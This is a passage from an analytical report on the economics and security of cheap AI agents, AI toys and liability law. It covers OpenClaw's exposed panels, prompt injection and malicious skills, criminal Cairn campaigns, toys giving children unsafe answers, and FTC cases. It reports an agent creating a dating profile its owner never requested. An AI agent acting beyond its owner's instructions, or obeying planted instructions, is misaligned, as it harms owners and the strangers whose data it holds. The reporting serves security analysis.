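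Ronacher complained that customers who buy through third parties cannot easily verify which version of a model they are getting, how compressed it is or what happens to their data. This may be another market for lemons. In Ronacher's hypothetical example, a customer pays for DeepSeek Flash and gets a 1.5-bit version of it. The example shows only that resellers have the opportunity and a motive to do this, because Ronacher did not estimate how often it happens.

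Subscriptions make prices even less informative. 虎嗅网 cites a programmer, Steve Yegge, who used 12 subscriptions to build a game and consumed about $90,000 worth of tokens a month at list prices. If each subscription cost $200, a price the article mentions, he paid $2,400 a month, less than 3% of the list price. A user can't tell from such a bill whether the underlying model is cheap or expensive.

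A business could check for substitution by running its own test. Suppose the genuine model completes 80% of a set of tasks and a compressed copy completes 75%. The business would need a little over 500 tasks to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Running them at 3 cents each would cost about $16, but writing 500 tasks that a computer can mark would cost far more, and few individual users would attempt it. The test would also miss a copy that completes just as many tasks but is more likely to reveal secrets, and a reseller who recognised the test could serve the genuine model until it was over.

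## OpenClaw, a free agent installed on personal computers

OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that people install on their computers and control by chat message. It spread quickly in early 2026, and security researchers counted and tested installations almost from the start, so it provides some of the best evidence of what happens when many people run a cheap agent. Some of its weaknesses resemble those of the cameras that Mirai infected. But its developers fixed flaws much faster than the camera makers did, and the known problems mostly endanger the people who installed it.

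### A hobby project that spread

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January it was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, it became Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and OpenClaw three days later. In February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would look after OpenClaw. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI gives the foundation money and technical support. By 2 March, 247,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project.

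The program sends the owner's requests to an AI model and carries out the actions the model chooses. It can read and write files, run commands, and use any email, calendar or messaging account the owner connects. Owners talk to it through chat apps such as Signal, Telegram or Discord. Some small businesses and freelancers use it to find sales leads.

The program is free, so the running cost is mainly the price of the model, which the owner picks. At the list prices in the previous section, an agent that reads a million tokens a day and writes 100,000 would cost $360 a month with Claude Fable 5.2 and about $5 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A small model running on the owner's hardware has no charge per task. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises one user's experience of running OpenClaw this way on a Mac mini. Because models differ so much in their resistance to planted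 instructions, choosing a cheaper one may also make the agent easier for outsiders to manipulate.

### Control panels open to the internet

Owners can also manage OpenClaw through a control panel in a web browser. By default, only the computer that runs the agent can reach this panel, and the project's documentation recommends an encrypted connection for remote use. Many owners put the panel directly on the internet instead. Tenable, a security company, reports that researchers found many panels without a password. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, describes a researcher who found hundreds of exposed panels. The researcher obtained the stored credentials for owners' other accounts and took control by giving the agent orders in its chat window.

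OpenClaw's owners bear more of the blame than owners of the cameras Mirai infected, because OpenClaw's panel was closed by default, while the cameras shipped with a known password. But BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* attributes part of the exposure to one-click installation scripts that often leave out security steps.

Counts of exposed panels disagree widely, partly because the methods differ. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* says the company searched its records for web pages with the panel's title. SecurityScorecard, a security company, also scanned the internet. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* gives SecurityScorecard's early count of distinct addresses, and Constantinescu's (2026) *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* gives a much larger one from soon afterwards. Claw Times reposted an interview from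 the RSAC 2026 security conference in which Etay Maor of Cato Networks searched Censys live and got the highest number.

Three sources give later Censys figures. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports how many installations answered a probe on 31 March. *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026) follows the spread from the first panel onwards, and *Companies are building with AI* (Sabin, 2026) gives the latest count.

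| Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Who counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | 2 | Censys | Pogorelec |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys | Censys |
| February | 28,663 addresses | SecurityScorecard | Techzine |
| February | More than 135,000 | SecurityScorecard | Constantinescu |
| RSAC 2026 | Almost 500,000 | Cato Networks, using Censys | Claw Times |
| 31 March | 63,070 | Censys | CyberDesserts |
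| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys | Pogorelec |
| Published in October | More than 54,000 | Censys | Sabin |

Maor's figure of half a million and the figure of 63,070 both came from Censys data, so different search terms probably explain much of the gap. A broad search can pick up old records, duplicates and pages that merely mention the product. Censys's own counts roughly quadrupled between the end of January and 7 April, which doesn't fit CyberDesserts's conclusion that exposure had fallen sharply since a peak in February. Looser counting may explain most of that peak.

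The latest figure, 54,000, is 37% below April's. Sabin does not date it exactly, but the wider count of AI software in the same article is from July. Owners may have secured their panels, or they may have lost interest and switched the agent off.

SecurityScorecard judged that 12,812 of its 28,663 addresses with exposed panels, or 45%, would let an attacker run programs on the machine. Counts of exposed panels leave out other machines that were at risk. According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, a flaw in early versions let a malicious web page take over an agent even if only the agent's own computer could reach the panel.

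### Broad access, planted instructions and bad add-ons

The user with the Mac mini tested what the agent could access. It had a folder to work in, but it could also read, change and delete files elsewhere on the computer, though it refused one request to create a file outside the folder. It could also run commands. The sandbox, a walled-off area for running untrusted code, was switched off, which OpenClaw's built-in security check flagged as a critical problem. By the time of the test, in autumn 2026, the project had received months of bad publicity about security. One of its maintainers had warned early on that anyone who couldn't use a command line should stay away from OpenClaw.

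An agent with this much access can cause trouble even without an attacker. A computer science student told his agent to explore what it could do, and later found that it had created a profile for him on an experimental dating site and was screening possible matches. Another profile on the site used photos of a Malaysian model without her consent, though a person rather than an agent may have chosen them.

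Prompt injection makes broad access more dangerous, because an attacker who plants instructions can use whatever the agent can use. In eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, Cisco's researchers warn that OpenClaw has reportedly leaked plaintext passwords and access keys, which attackers could steal through planted instructions or unsecured connections.

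The public add-on store, ClawHub, offers "skills", folders of instructions for particular tasks. Researchers demonstrated a poisoned skill on 26 January 2026, according to MITRE. Tenable reports that the security firm Koi then identified a few hundred malicious skills in the store. Valiukas's *138 security flaws in 63 days* cites a larger Cisco study in which 26% of 31,000 agent skills had at least one vulnerability. That figure includes honest mistakes, so it is not the share of skills that are malicious.

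The store still had security problems in June. *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more harmful skills, two of them designed to steal data from Macs. That same week, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) described a different weakness, which lets someone publish under a name that users associate with another developer.

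The harmful skills somewhat resemble the unofficial app stores on Kimwolf's television boxes, because in both cases the owner installs the malware while trying to get a useful feature. But no evidence has emerged that OpenClaw itself came with malware, as many of the boxes did.

### How quickly repairs reach users

OpenClaw's developers fixed the web-page flaw in late January, before its public disclosure on 3 February. Xiongmai, by contrast, recalled its older cameras a year and a half after learning about their weakness.

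Other flaws followed, and Valiukas counted 138, seven of them critical, in the 63 days from 2 February, an average of 2.2 a day. Many reports included a fix. In *Eight Critical Bugs, One Day*, oolong-tea-2026 describes how one researcher reported eight critical flaws on 19 March and submitted a working fix for each. According to ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft*, attackers could combine a later group of four flaws to steal data and plant hidden access. These four affected every version before the patch of 23 April.

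The security firm Trail of Bits later audited the project. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the audit confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of them serious and none critical, and that the developers fixed everything that needed action. Several arose because permissions did not carry over properly when an agent handled a request in multiple steps. A long-running task could also keep using access that its owner had withdrawn. The fall from 138 flaws to 24 is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how much safer the software became, because different people found the flaws using different methods.

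OpenClaw had no central way to update or shut down every copy, so a fix protected only the owners who installed it. Claw Times reported in the spring that most owners had not updated their copies after a compromise. Censys has found that people are also slow to update similar software they host themselves. Of the exposed servers running n8n, a tool for connecting AI agents to other services, 76.1% of those that reported a version were on one with a possible critical flaw. Exposed copies of Jenkins, a tool for software developers, moved to newer versions at 5% to 9% a month.

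If OpenClaw's owners updated at the Jenkins rate, and each month's updaters were a random selection of those still on an old version, between 32% and 54% of owners would still have an old version after a year. In practice that share would fall more slowly, because some owners have forgotten that their copy exists. Censys found that the oldest versions of four business products kept almost the same share of installations from January 2024 to May 2026.

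A camera that cannot receive updates is vulnerable until its owner unplugs it. Fixes for OpenClaw have typically been available within days or weeks, and an owner who hears about one can install it for free. But an abandoned copy on a rented server is not much safer than the camera, because no one is installing the fixes.

In March 2026 Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw by government agencies, state-owned companies and banks, even as some local governments announced support for businesses built around it. In February Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing a product based on it internally.

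### Why the defaults were weak

Price competition is a poor explanation for OpenClaw's default settings. Nobody can undercut a free program, and turning on a sandbox by default would have added little to its developers' expenses. Price competition probably matters more for the models that owners connect to OpenClaw and for companies that sell hosting or installation.

Competition for users explains more than competition on price. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, made installation faster by postponing the complicated settings. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), summarising a critical article in The Register, notes that the release had a sandbox that was off by default and a new password store that did not encrypt passwords. This fits Anderson's point about shipping early and fixing the product later. Users of a free program bring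 no revenue, but popularity is still valuable. Steinberger got a job at OpenAI, and Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on the software.

Users may also have wanted full access, because a sandboxed agent can do less and much of what OpenClaw offers is an agent that can use the whole computer. Steinberger advertised the choice: "Full access or sandboxed—your choice." If owners understand the risk, bear it alone and still prefer full access, their choice is not evidence of a market failure, but owners who have never opened the settings page have not made that choice. Safer alternatives exist, such as NanoClaw, which isolates each agent more strictly, but beginners may not know why that matters.

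Volunteer development seems to explain the flaws better than it explains the defaults. At first nobody had a budget for finding bugs, and the eight found on 19 March had been there all along. That changed when OpenAI backed a wider programme that included the Trail of Bits audit. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 64 proposed code changes across 19 open-source projects in the programme's first week. Yet the sandbox was still off after the money arrived. If lack of money had been the main reason for weak defaults, the sandbox setting should have been one of the first things to change.

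Paid products from large companies have similar security problems. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that any other extension in a user's browser could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, because Claude for Chrome did not check whether a click was genuine. Anthropic had money, a brand to protect and paying customers, so these problems cannot be due only to a product being free.

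### Harm to owners and harm to strangers

Most of these weaknesses threaten the owner first. The owner loses any deleted files and any money a thief can reach with stolen passwords. Some of the losses also fall on other people. A freelancer's agent may hold clients' emails, and a criminal with access to someone's messaging account can defraud their friends.

Mirai, by contrast, mainly hurt people with no connection to the devices' owners. At its peak it controlled about 600,000 devices, seven times the number of exposed OpenClaw panels that Censys counted on 7 April. As of early December 2026, no attack near that scale by hijacked consumer agents appears to have come to light.

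Scanning evidence also suggests limited interest, at least in the spring. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports from volunteers' sensors, described a sensor that recorded 52 requests for OpenClaw and other AI files between 10 March and 13 April. All of them came from one internet address, which seemed to be the only one in the centre's reports making such requests. One sensor picks up far less traffic than the network telescope that recorded Mirai, but a self-spreading program would probably have produced more requests. But BestHub mentions an experiment in which an intruder took over a deliberately exposed agent within minutes, so the danger to an individual owner may be greater than the SANS figure suggests.

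There were enough machines for a sizeable attack. If each of the 54,000 exposed installations could send 20 megabits per second (an invented figure), together they would produce about 1.1 terabits per second, slightly more than the attack on OVH. If only 45% were open to takeover, as in SecurityScorecard's sample, the total would be about 0.5 terabits per second, a little less than the attack on Krebs.

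Nobody has built such a botnet, probably partly because the passwords an agent holds are worth more than its internet connection. Criminals who want bandwidth can already hijack millions of television boxes, so they have less reason to use an agent for that when they could rob its owner. A few hijacked agents could also do harm without anyone noticing, for instance by sending convincing messages to their owners' contacts, and internet scans would not detect this.

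### Criminals with agents of their own

Criminals have caused much clearer harm with agents they run themselves. Snorre Fagerland (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, a report for the security company NorForge, found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably in criminal use. Cairn is a free program that coordinates several AI agents working towards a goal. The agents post their findings on a shared board, and each uses the others' findings to decide what to try next. The criminals had made the same mistake as OpenClaw's users and left their panels open, so Fagerland could watch them work.

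Fourteen of the panels, which together held over 1,100 attack projects, appeared to belong to one Chinese-speaking group. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, attributes the campaign to a single hacker, who began on 25 September. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had succeeded at over 100 companies, including Deere, Cummins and SharkNinja. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours.

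Fagerland estimated that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, or $50 for each company breached. Roughly 8% of attempts succeeded, so each attempt cost about $4. The hacker seems to have combined DeepSeek with Anthropic's Claude Code, so the low cost did not depend only on the cheapest models.

The damage is harder to measure. Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, SharkNinja said the hacker had reached only a separate product-support site, and the reporters could not establish how much data the agents had taken overall. In September the security firm Gambit documented another campaign of agent-driven attacks, on 25 companies, in which the thieves took at least 600,000 credit card records.

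Such tools are now fairly common. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that monitors internet threats, counted about 4,200 exposed installations on 23 November (*Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). Some belong to security teams who test systems with permission, but the foundation also saw more than 80 addresses running these tools send traffic to its decoy servers in two weeks.

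Better defaults in OpenClaw would not prevent these attacks. Camera owners did not want their cameras to join a botnet, so safer cameras would have served both them and the public. But a criminal who installs Cairn wants an agent that breaks into websites, and would switch off any safeguard that interfered. The companies that supply the models can refuse such requests or close accounts, but neither measure works against a criminal who runs a downloaded open-weight model.

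## Toys and appliances with built-in chatbots

An AI toy is a connected device with a microphone, and it talks using the same kind of model that runs an AI agent. Many of these toys come from little-known companies and are sold through large online marketplaces, as were the television boxes that Kimwolf infected. But the toy's model usually runs on a company's servers, so that company can improve it, replace it or switch it off long after the sale. No one had such control over the cameras that Mirai infected in 2016. Companies have used this control on toys, mostly after bad publicity.

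### How a toy holds a conversation

Talking toys used to follow a script. Mattel's Hello Barbie of 2015 sent a child's words to a server, which picked the best match from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. A current AI toy typically works like this:

1. The toy records the child and sends the recording over the internet.
2. A server turns the speech into text and adds the toy maker's instructions, such as the character to play. It may also add facts about the child and earlier conversations.
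3. An AI model, which the toy maker rents from a provider such as OpenAI or Google, writes a reply.
4. A filter belonging to the toy maker or the provider may check the reply.
5. The toy speaks it.

A toy maker therefore needs little expertise in AI. China alone has over 1,500 AI toy companies, according to *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group. The four toys bought for the report cost $97 to $199. A year later, child safety groups found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site at $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

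Every reply from an AI toy costs its maker a little, while an ordinary doll costs its maker nothing after the sale. Suppose a child talks to a toy for half an hour a day and gets four replies a minute. If the model reads 2,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation before each reply and writes 50, a month's play uses 7.2 million input tokens and 180,000 output tokens. The table applies the list prices from the section on model tests. It leaves out the cost of handling speech and the discounts for rereading stored text.

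| Model | Cost per month | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | $1.06 | $38 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.66 | $60 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | $16.20 | $583 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $64.80 | $2,333 |

The price of a $99 toy cannot cover three years of Sol, so its maker has to choose a cheap model, charge a subscription, or rely on the child losing interest. FoloToy, a Singapore company that makes a teddy bear called Kumma, was introducing a $4.90 monthly subscription when Murray and colleagues wrote, and the chatbot in a plastic bunny from the Chinese company Alilo costs $4.99. A maker without a subscription loses money on every child who keeps playing. It can reduce the loss at any time by switching to a cheaper model, and few parents would notice.

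### What the testers heard

PIRG's researchers talked to the toys, setting the user's age to five where a toy allowed it. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. One of the four toys could not hold an internet connection long enough to be tested. PIRG tested more toys in December 2025 and another seven for its November 2026 report.

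| Round | Toy | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Miko 3 robot | $199 | Deflected most questions, but told a "five-year-old" where to find matches |
| November 2025 | Curio's Grok rocket | $99 | Refused most questions, even in long conversations |
| November 2025 | Kumma | $99 | Said where to find knives and pills, and discussed sex in detail |
| December 2025 | Alilo bunny | $84.99 | Discussed sex in detail |
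| December 2025 | Kumma | $99 | No longer explained sexual fetishes or how to light matches |
| November 2026 | GoLabs panda | $120 | Listed ten places to find knives, and gave sexually explicit answers |
| November 2026 | Alilo bunny | – | Failed in much the same way as in 2025 |
| November 2026 | Kumma | $99 | Cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones |

The researchers published examples of failures but no failure rates, so their tests don't show how often the toys fail. The toys also gave different answers to the same question on different occasions. The researchers steered the conversations and accepted that a child was unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. But Kumma raised sexual topics that nobody had mentioned, which is harder to attribute to the researchers' steering.

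Price was a poor guide to safety. Kumma and Curio's Grok cost the same but behaved very differently, while the panda cost more than either and did badly. A parent would not have learned much more by trying a toy for a few minutes, because all three working toys in the first round tended to dodge adult subjects in short exchanges. Landymore reports in *Another AI-Powered Children’s Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that Kumma took about ten minutes to reach sexual topics and the bunny about twenty. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so toy makers had some warning.

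The Miko 3 robot retained little from one exchange to the next. Murray and colleagues thought that this made it less engaging but gave unsuitable subjects fewer chances to come up. A short memory also saves money because the model processes less text. Limiting memory can therefore make a toy both cheaper to run and safer, although a maker competing for children's attention has a reason to give its toy a longer memory.

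Most of the harm from a bad conversation stays in the buyer's household, and parents would presumably pay to prevent it if they could recognise a safer toy. The toy market is therefore closer to Akerlof's used-car market than to the market for the cameras that Mirai infected. Some toys also affect visitors, however. In 2026 PIRG found that Curio's rocket and a robotic pet called Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on, without visitors' agreement.

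### The suspension and return of Kumma

PIRG published its first results on 13 November 2025. The next day, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, whose Kumma bear used GPT-4o by default. OPB's *consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025) quotes OpenAI's confirmation, "We suspended this developer". Futurism reported that FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only the bear, but then stopped selling all its products.

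The bear was back on sale within two weeks. FoloToy said it had spent a week reviewing and testing its safety systems and had deployed new rules through its cloud service. Accounts conflict on which model the new version uses. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 among the choices in the bear's web portal and inferred that the suspension was over.

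That inference looks doubtful now. In March 2026 OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy continued to advertise GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggests that the advertising may have been false, or that the company may have opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Nobody outside the companies seems to know which explanation is right, and parents have no way to find out.

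Kumma, FoloToy's bear, behaved better, whichever model it was running. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) reported the improvement in December, and Kumma still did well eleven months later. The improvement may be due to the new model, FoloToy's own filters or both. FoloToy had told PIRG that it used its own filtering system rather than OpenAI's.

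The bears' conversation came from servers, so FoloToy could repair bears already sold without their owners doing anything, whereas owners had to install Xiongmai's camera patch. FoloToy finished the repair about two weeks after the bad publicity. The suspension may have mattered more as a public embarrassment than as a technical barrier, since the company could replace OpenAI with a competitor.

### When a provider has reason to act

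A provider loses little revenue by cutting off a small toy maker. If 20,000 toys (an invented number) each used Luna as in the table above, the bill would be about $33,000 a month. OpenAI had announced a partnership with Mattel, one of the world's largest toy companies, earlier in 2025, and a scandal over a teddy bear could have put far more money at risk. A provider would presumably be more reluctant to suspend a customer the size of Mattel.

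The provider also has to know about the problem. OpenAI says it runs automatic checks on the use of its models, but it suspended FoloToy after a consumer group's report. Alilo's bunny was harder to deal with because Alilo advertised it as running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, while OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no traffic from its domain. Alilo may have reached the model through a reseller, or not used it at all. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed" review in December 2025, and the bunny failed again the following November.

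AI providers could check for toy makers among their customers before a scandal, but mostly they have not tried very hard. When PIRG's researchers signed up for developer accounts, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked whether the product was for minors. The researchers still built a chatbot that imitated a child's teddy bear on Anthropic's platform, as well as on Google's and OpenAI's, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Each chatbot took less than 15 minutes to build.

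Landymore reports that Google forbids developers to use its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys that claimed to use them. In a case study about the maker of Miko 3, Google had even seemed to imply that its Gemini model helped keep the company's robots within bounds. OpenAI accepts toy makers as customers and makes them responsible for keeping children safe, although it bars children under 13 from ChatGPT.

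Asking every new developer whether children will use its product would cost a provider almost nothing, though a maker could lie. Testing each toy in hour-long conversations would cost more, and much of the benefit would go to parents and the toy's brand. The provider in Tsoy's model underspends on safety for the same reason. Providers therefore have more reason to react to a scandal that names them than to prevent one that might never happen.

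Retailers can also control which toys reach buyers. On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe. Amazon replied that it required sellers to follow the law. Ten days later it was removing many AI toys and introducing strict checks, according to *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026). A retailer can stop selling a bad toy whichever model it uses, but cannot repair the ones already sold. New York has chosen a blunter measure. *New York bans AI chatbot toys* (Cluley) reports that the state will ban making and selling chatbot toys for five years from the end of February 2027.

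### Bondu's open console

Central control also gives an attacker a single place to break in. *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (Thacker, 2026) describes a near miss of this kind at Bondu, whose toys used OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini. Thacker, a security researcher, examined the toys in January 2026 because a neighbour had ordered two. The premium price, a safety page and two certifications made a good first impression.

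Thacker's friend Joel Margolis then noticed an unfamiliar web address in the site's security settings. It led to the company's own administration console, which let in anyone with a Google account. The console showed transcripts of tens of thousands of conversations, along with children's names and birth dates, relatives' names, and parents' goals for the toy. It could also restart the toys and update their firmware, the software that runs them. A separate flaw let anyone who guessed the right ID see a child's profile.

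Margolis emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 on a Saturday afternoon, contacted its chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later, and sent him a full report at 6:44. The console went offline at 6:54. By the next day Bondu had fixed both flaws and several others that its engineers had found. After checking its access logs, the company told the researchers that nobody else had got in, but the only evidence for this comes from the company.

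The repair was far faster than any in the history of Mirai, and it protected every customer at once. But the flaw had also exposed every customer at once. Mirai had to break into each camera separately, whereas a criminal who found Bondu's console first could have read every child's conversations and perhaps installed malicious firmware on every toy. Even without an attacker, the company's whole staff had access to the data because they shared customer support work. US Senator Maggie Hassan raised this staff access in a letter demanding answers from Bondu.

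Buyers could not have learned any of this from the price or the safety page. Tests of what a toy says would not reveal it either, because they examine a different part of the product. In the same month, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable", partly on privacy grounds. The assessment covered Bondu, Miko 3 and Curio's Grem.

### When the maker closes, and when the model is in the product

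A toy that depends on a server stops talking when nobody pays for the server, even if the toy was expensive. The company behind Moxie, an $800 robot for children, went out of business in 2024. The robots stopped working, and parents had to explain this to children who had grown attached to them.

A robot that has gone silent is less of a risk to people other than its owner than an abandoned camera that still works and accepts a known password. But the robot may still pose some risk if its hardware keeps trying to reach the maker's old servers. A criminal might take over a bankrupt toy maker's expired domain name, much as XLab took over one of Kimwolf's, and might then be able to control the toys, depending on how carefully they check where instructions come from.

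A toy that can use several models depends less on any one provider. Kumma's owners could choose another model in the web portal, so the bear might have kept working after losing one provider. This flexibility also makes suspension a weaker safeguard, because a maker that can easily replace a provider can do so to escape that provider's rules. The replacement model may also behave worse. When PIRG switched Kumma to a model from the French company Mistral, the bear gave especially detailed instructions for lighting a match.

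Running the model inside the product avoids some of these problems. The maker pays nothing per reply, the product can keep working after the maker closes, and the maker need not keep a central store of conversations that someone could expose. But a provider can no longer monitor how people use the model or switch it off, so fixing a flaw depends on the maker sending an update and the product installing it. With an open-weight model, the original developer may not know that the product exists. If the maker closes, a toy with a flaw like Kumma's would have that flaw for as long as the toy worked.

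An open-weight model on the toy maker's own server falls in between. The toy maker can still repair every toy at once, but the model's developer cannot cut off the company's access. A company might choose this arrangement because it has lost a provider's approval, because it wants to avoid asking for approval, or because open-weight models are cheap.

Samsung's expensive Family Hub refrigerators combine both designs. A camera inside recognises common foods with a model that runs on the refrigerator, and for 2026 Samsung added Google's hosted Gemini to recognise more. Samsung promises up to seven years of software updates for its connected appliances. If those years run from a model's launch, someone who buys the refrigerator three years later gets at most four years of updates for a machine that may last fifteen. After updates end, mistaking one vegetable for another would be harmless, but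 the refrigerator would still be a computer on the home network, without new security fixes. Some laws now require makers to state how long updates will last, which at least lets buyers compare products.

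## Lawsuits and product liability

Someone who loses files to a faulty agent, or whose website goes down under traffic from hijacked cameras, can seek damages from the manufacturer. If such claims regularly succeeded, manufacturers would have a financial reason to prevent harm even to people who aren't their customers. Claims over connected devices have hardly ever succeeded. A revised EU law makes some claims easier from December 2026, but it does not cover claims by companies that botnets attack.

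### What a maker expects to pay

Liability affects a maker's budget before any accident happens. In the first section's example, a maker that expects to pay for all the harm from its product spends $9 a unit on safety, which is the best level for everyone. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, analysed two gaps that weaken this incentive: victims may not sue, and the maker may not have enough money to pay them. If an accident does harm h, the maker has assets y and the chance of a lawsuit is q, the maker expects the accident to cost it

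q × (the smaller of h and y).

Suppose victims sue over one breach in twenty and always win. The maker then pays for 5% of the harm, an average of $25 for each $500 breach, and spends $1.24 a unit on safety instead of $9.

Lawyers call a maker judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The table adds this inability to pay and uses the same breach curve as before.

| Chance of a lawsuit | Most the maker can pay per breach | Share of the harm it expects to pay | Safety spending per unit | Chance of a breach |
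|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $500 | 100% | $9.00 | 2% |
| 100% | $100 | 20% | $3.47 | 4.5% |
| 5% | $500 | 5% | $1.24 | 8.9% |
| 5% | $100 | 1% | $0 | 20% |

Courts could in principle make up for victims who don't sue by raising the damages for those who do. If one victim in twenty sues, awarding that victim $10,000 for a $500 loss would restore the maker's full incentive to prevent the harm. But this fails against a small developer without the money to pay.

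Lawsuits over botnets are unlikely for several reasons. The victim of a DDoS attack sees thousands of internet addresses but not the brands of the devices behind them, and Rodríguez and colleagues could identify only about half of the infected devices in their sample. Device owners lose too little to hire a lawyer. The maker may also be in a country where a foreign judgment is hard to enforce. Vagle (2020), in *Cybersecurity and Moral Hazard*, calls the result moral hazard, an insurance term for the carelessness that can follow when someone else pays for a loss.

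### When a safety standard works better

Shavell also compared liability with a safety standard that every maker must meet. In his model, the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each product is, so it sets the standard that suits the average product.

Suppose that half of all agents can only edit a calendar and cause $100 of harm when they fail, while the other half can spend money and cause $900. With the same breach curve, the best safety spending is $3.47 for a calendar agent and $12.42 for an agent that can spend money. A standard based on the average harm of $500 requires $9 for every agent, which is too much for the calendar agents and too little for the others. The next table shows the average cost per agent, including safety spending and expected harm.

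| Share of the harm makers expect to pay | Liability alone | Standard alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $41.00 | $19.00 | $19.00 |
| 60% | $17.48 | $19.00 | $17.33 |
| 100% | $16.89 | $19.00 | $16.89 |

In this example, liability works better than the standard only if makers expect to pay more than about 38% of the harm. If they expect to pay 60%, makers of spending agents choose to spend $9.39, so the regulator can lower the standard to the $3.47 that suits calendar agents. At 5%, liability is too weak to improve on the standard alone. Both patterns follow from Shavell's general results.

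Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. For cheap agents, knowledge of the risk favours liability, because a developer knows far more than a regulator about what its agent can reach. The questions of whether the developer could pay and whether victims would sue favour a safety standard, especially for harm to strangers. Shavell noted that pollution victims may never sue because the harm is scattered and hard to trace, as is the harm from an attack by 100,000 cameras.

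### The Federal Trade Commission's cases

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought its first case over a connected device against TRENDnet in 2013. TRENDnet advertised its home cameras as secure, but according to the FTC, faulty software let anyone with a camera's internet address watch its video. After a hacker publicised the flaw in January 2012, others posted links to live video from nearly 700 cameras, some showing babies asleep in their cribs. TRENDnet had also sent customers' login details over the internet unencrypted, although free software could have protected them.

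The case against ASUS followed in 2016. Every ASUS router came with the username "admin" and the password "admin", and the FTC alleged that other flaws let hackers into more than 12,900 storage devices that customers had connected to their routers. The update checker often showed that a router was up to date when newer software with critical security fixes was available.

The FTC sued D-Link in 2017 over routers and cameras, some of which had the fixed username and password "guest". D-Link fought the case in court. That September, Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed three of the six counts to go ahead and dismissed the other three, giving the FTC a month to rewrite them (*Order re Motion to Dismiss*).

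The surviving counts accused D-Link of deceiving customers about its security. Two of the dismissed counts also alleged deception, but Donato found them too vague. One relied partly on a brochure with the word "SECURITY" in a corner. Donato thought no reasonable buyer would take the word as a promise of protection from hackers, since the product was a home security camera.

The third dismissed count is the most relevant to cases where a product causes harm but the company has not broken a promise. It accused D-Link of an unfair practice, which US law defines as one that causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers. The injury must also be one that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. The FTC had not identified anyone whose camera had been taken over or whose data had been stolen, even though it dated the flaws to 2011. Donato concluded that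 the complaint showed "a mere possibility of injury". An earlier case against the hotel company Wyndham had survived because the FTC could cite the theft of data from hundreds of thousands of customers and over $10.6 million in fraudulent charges.

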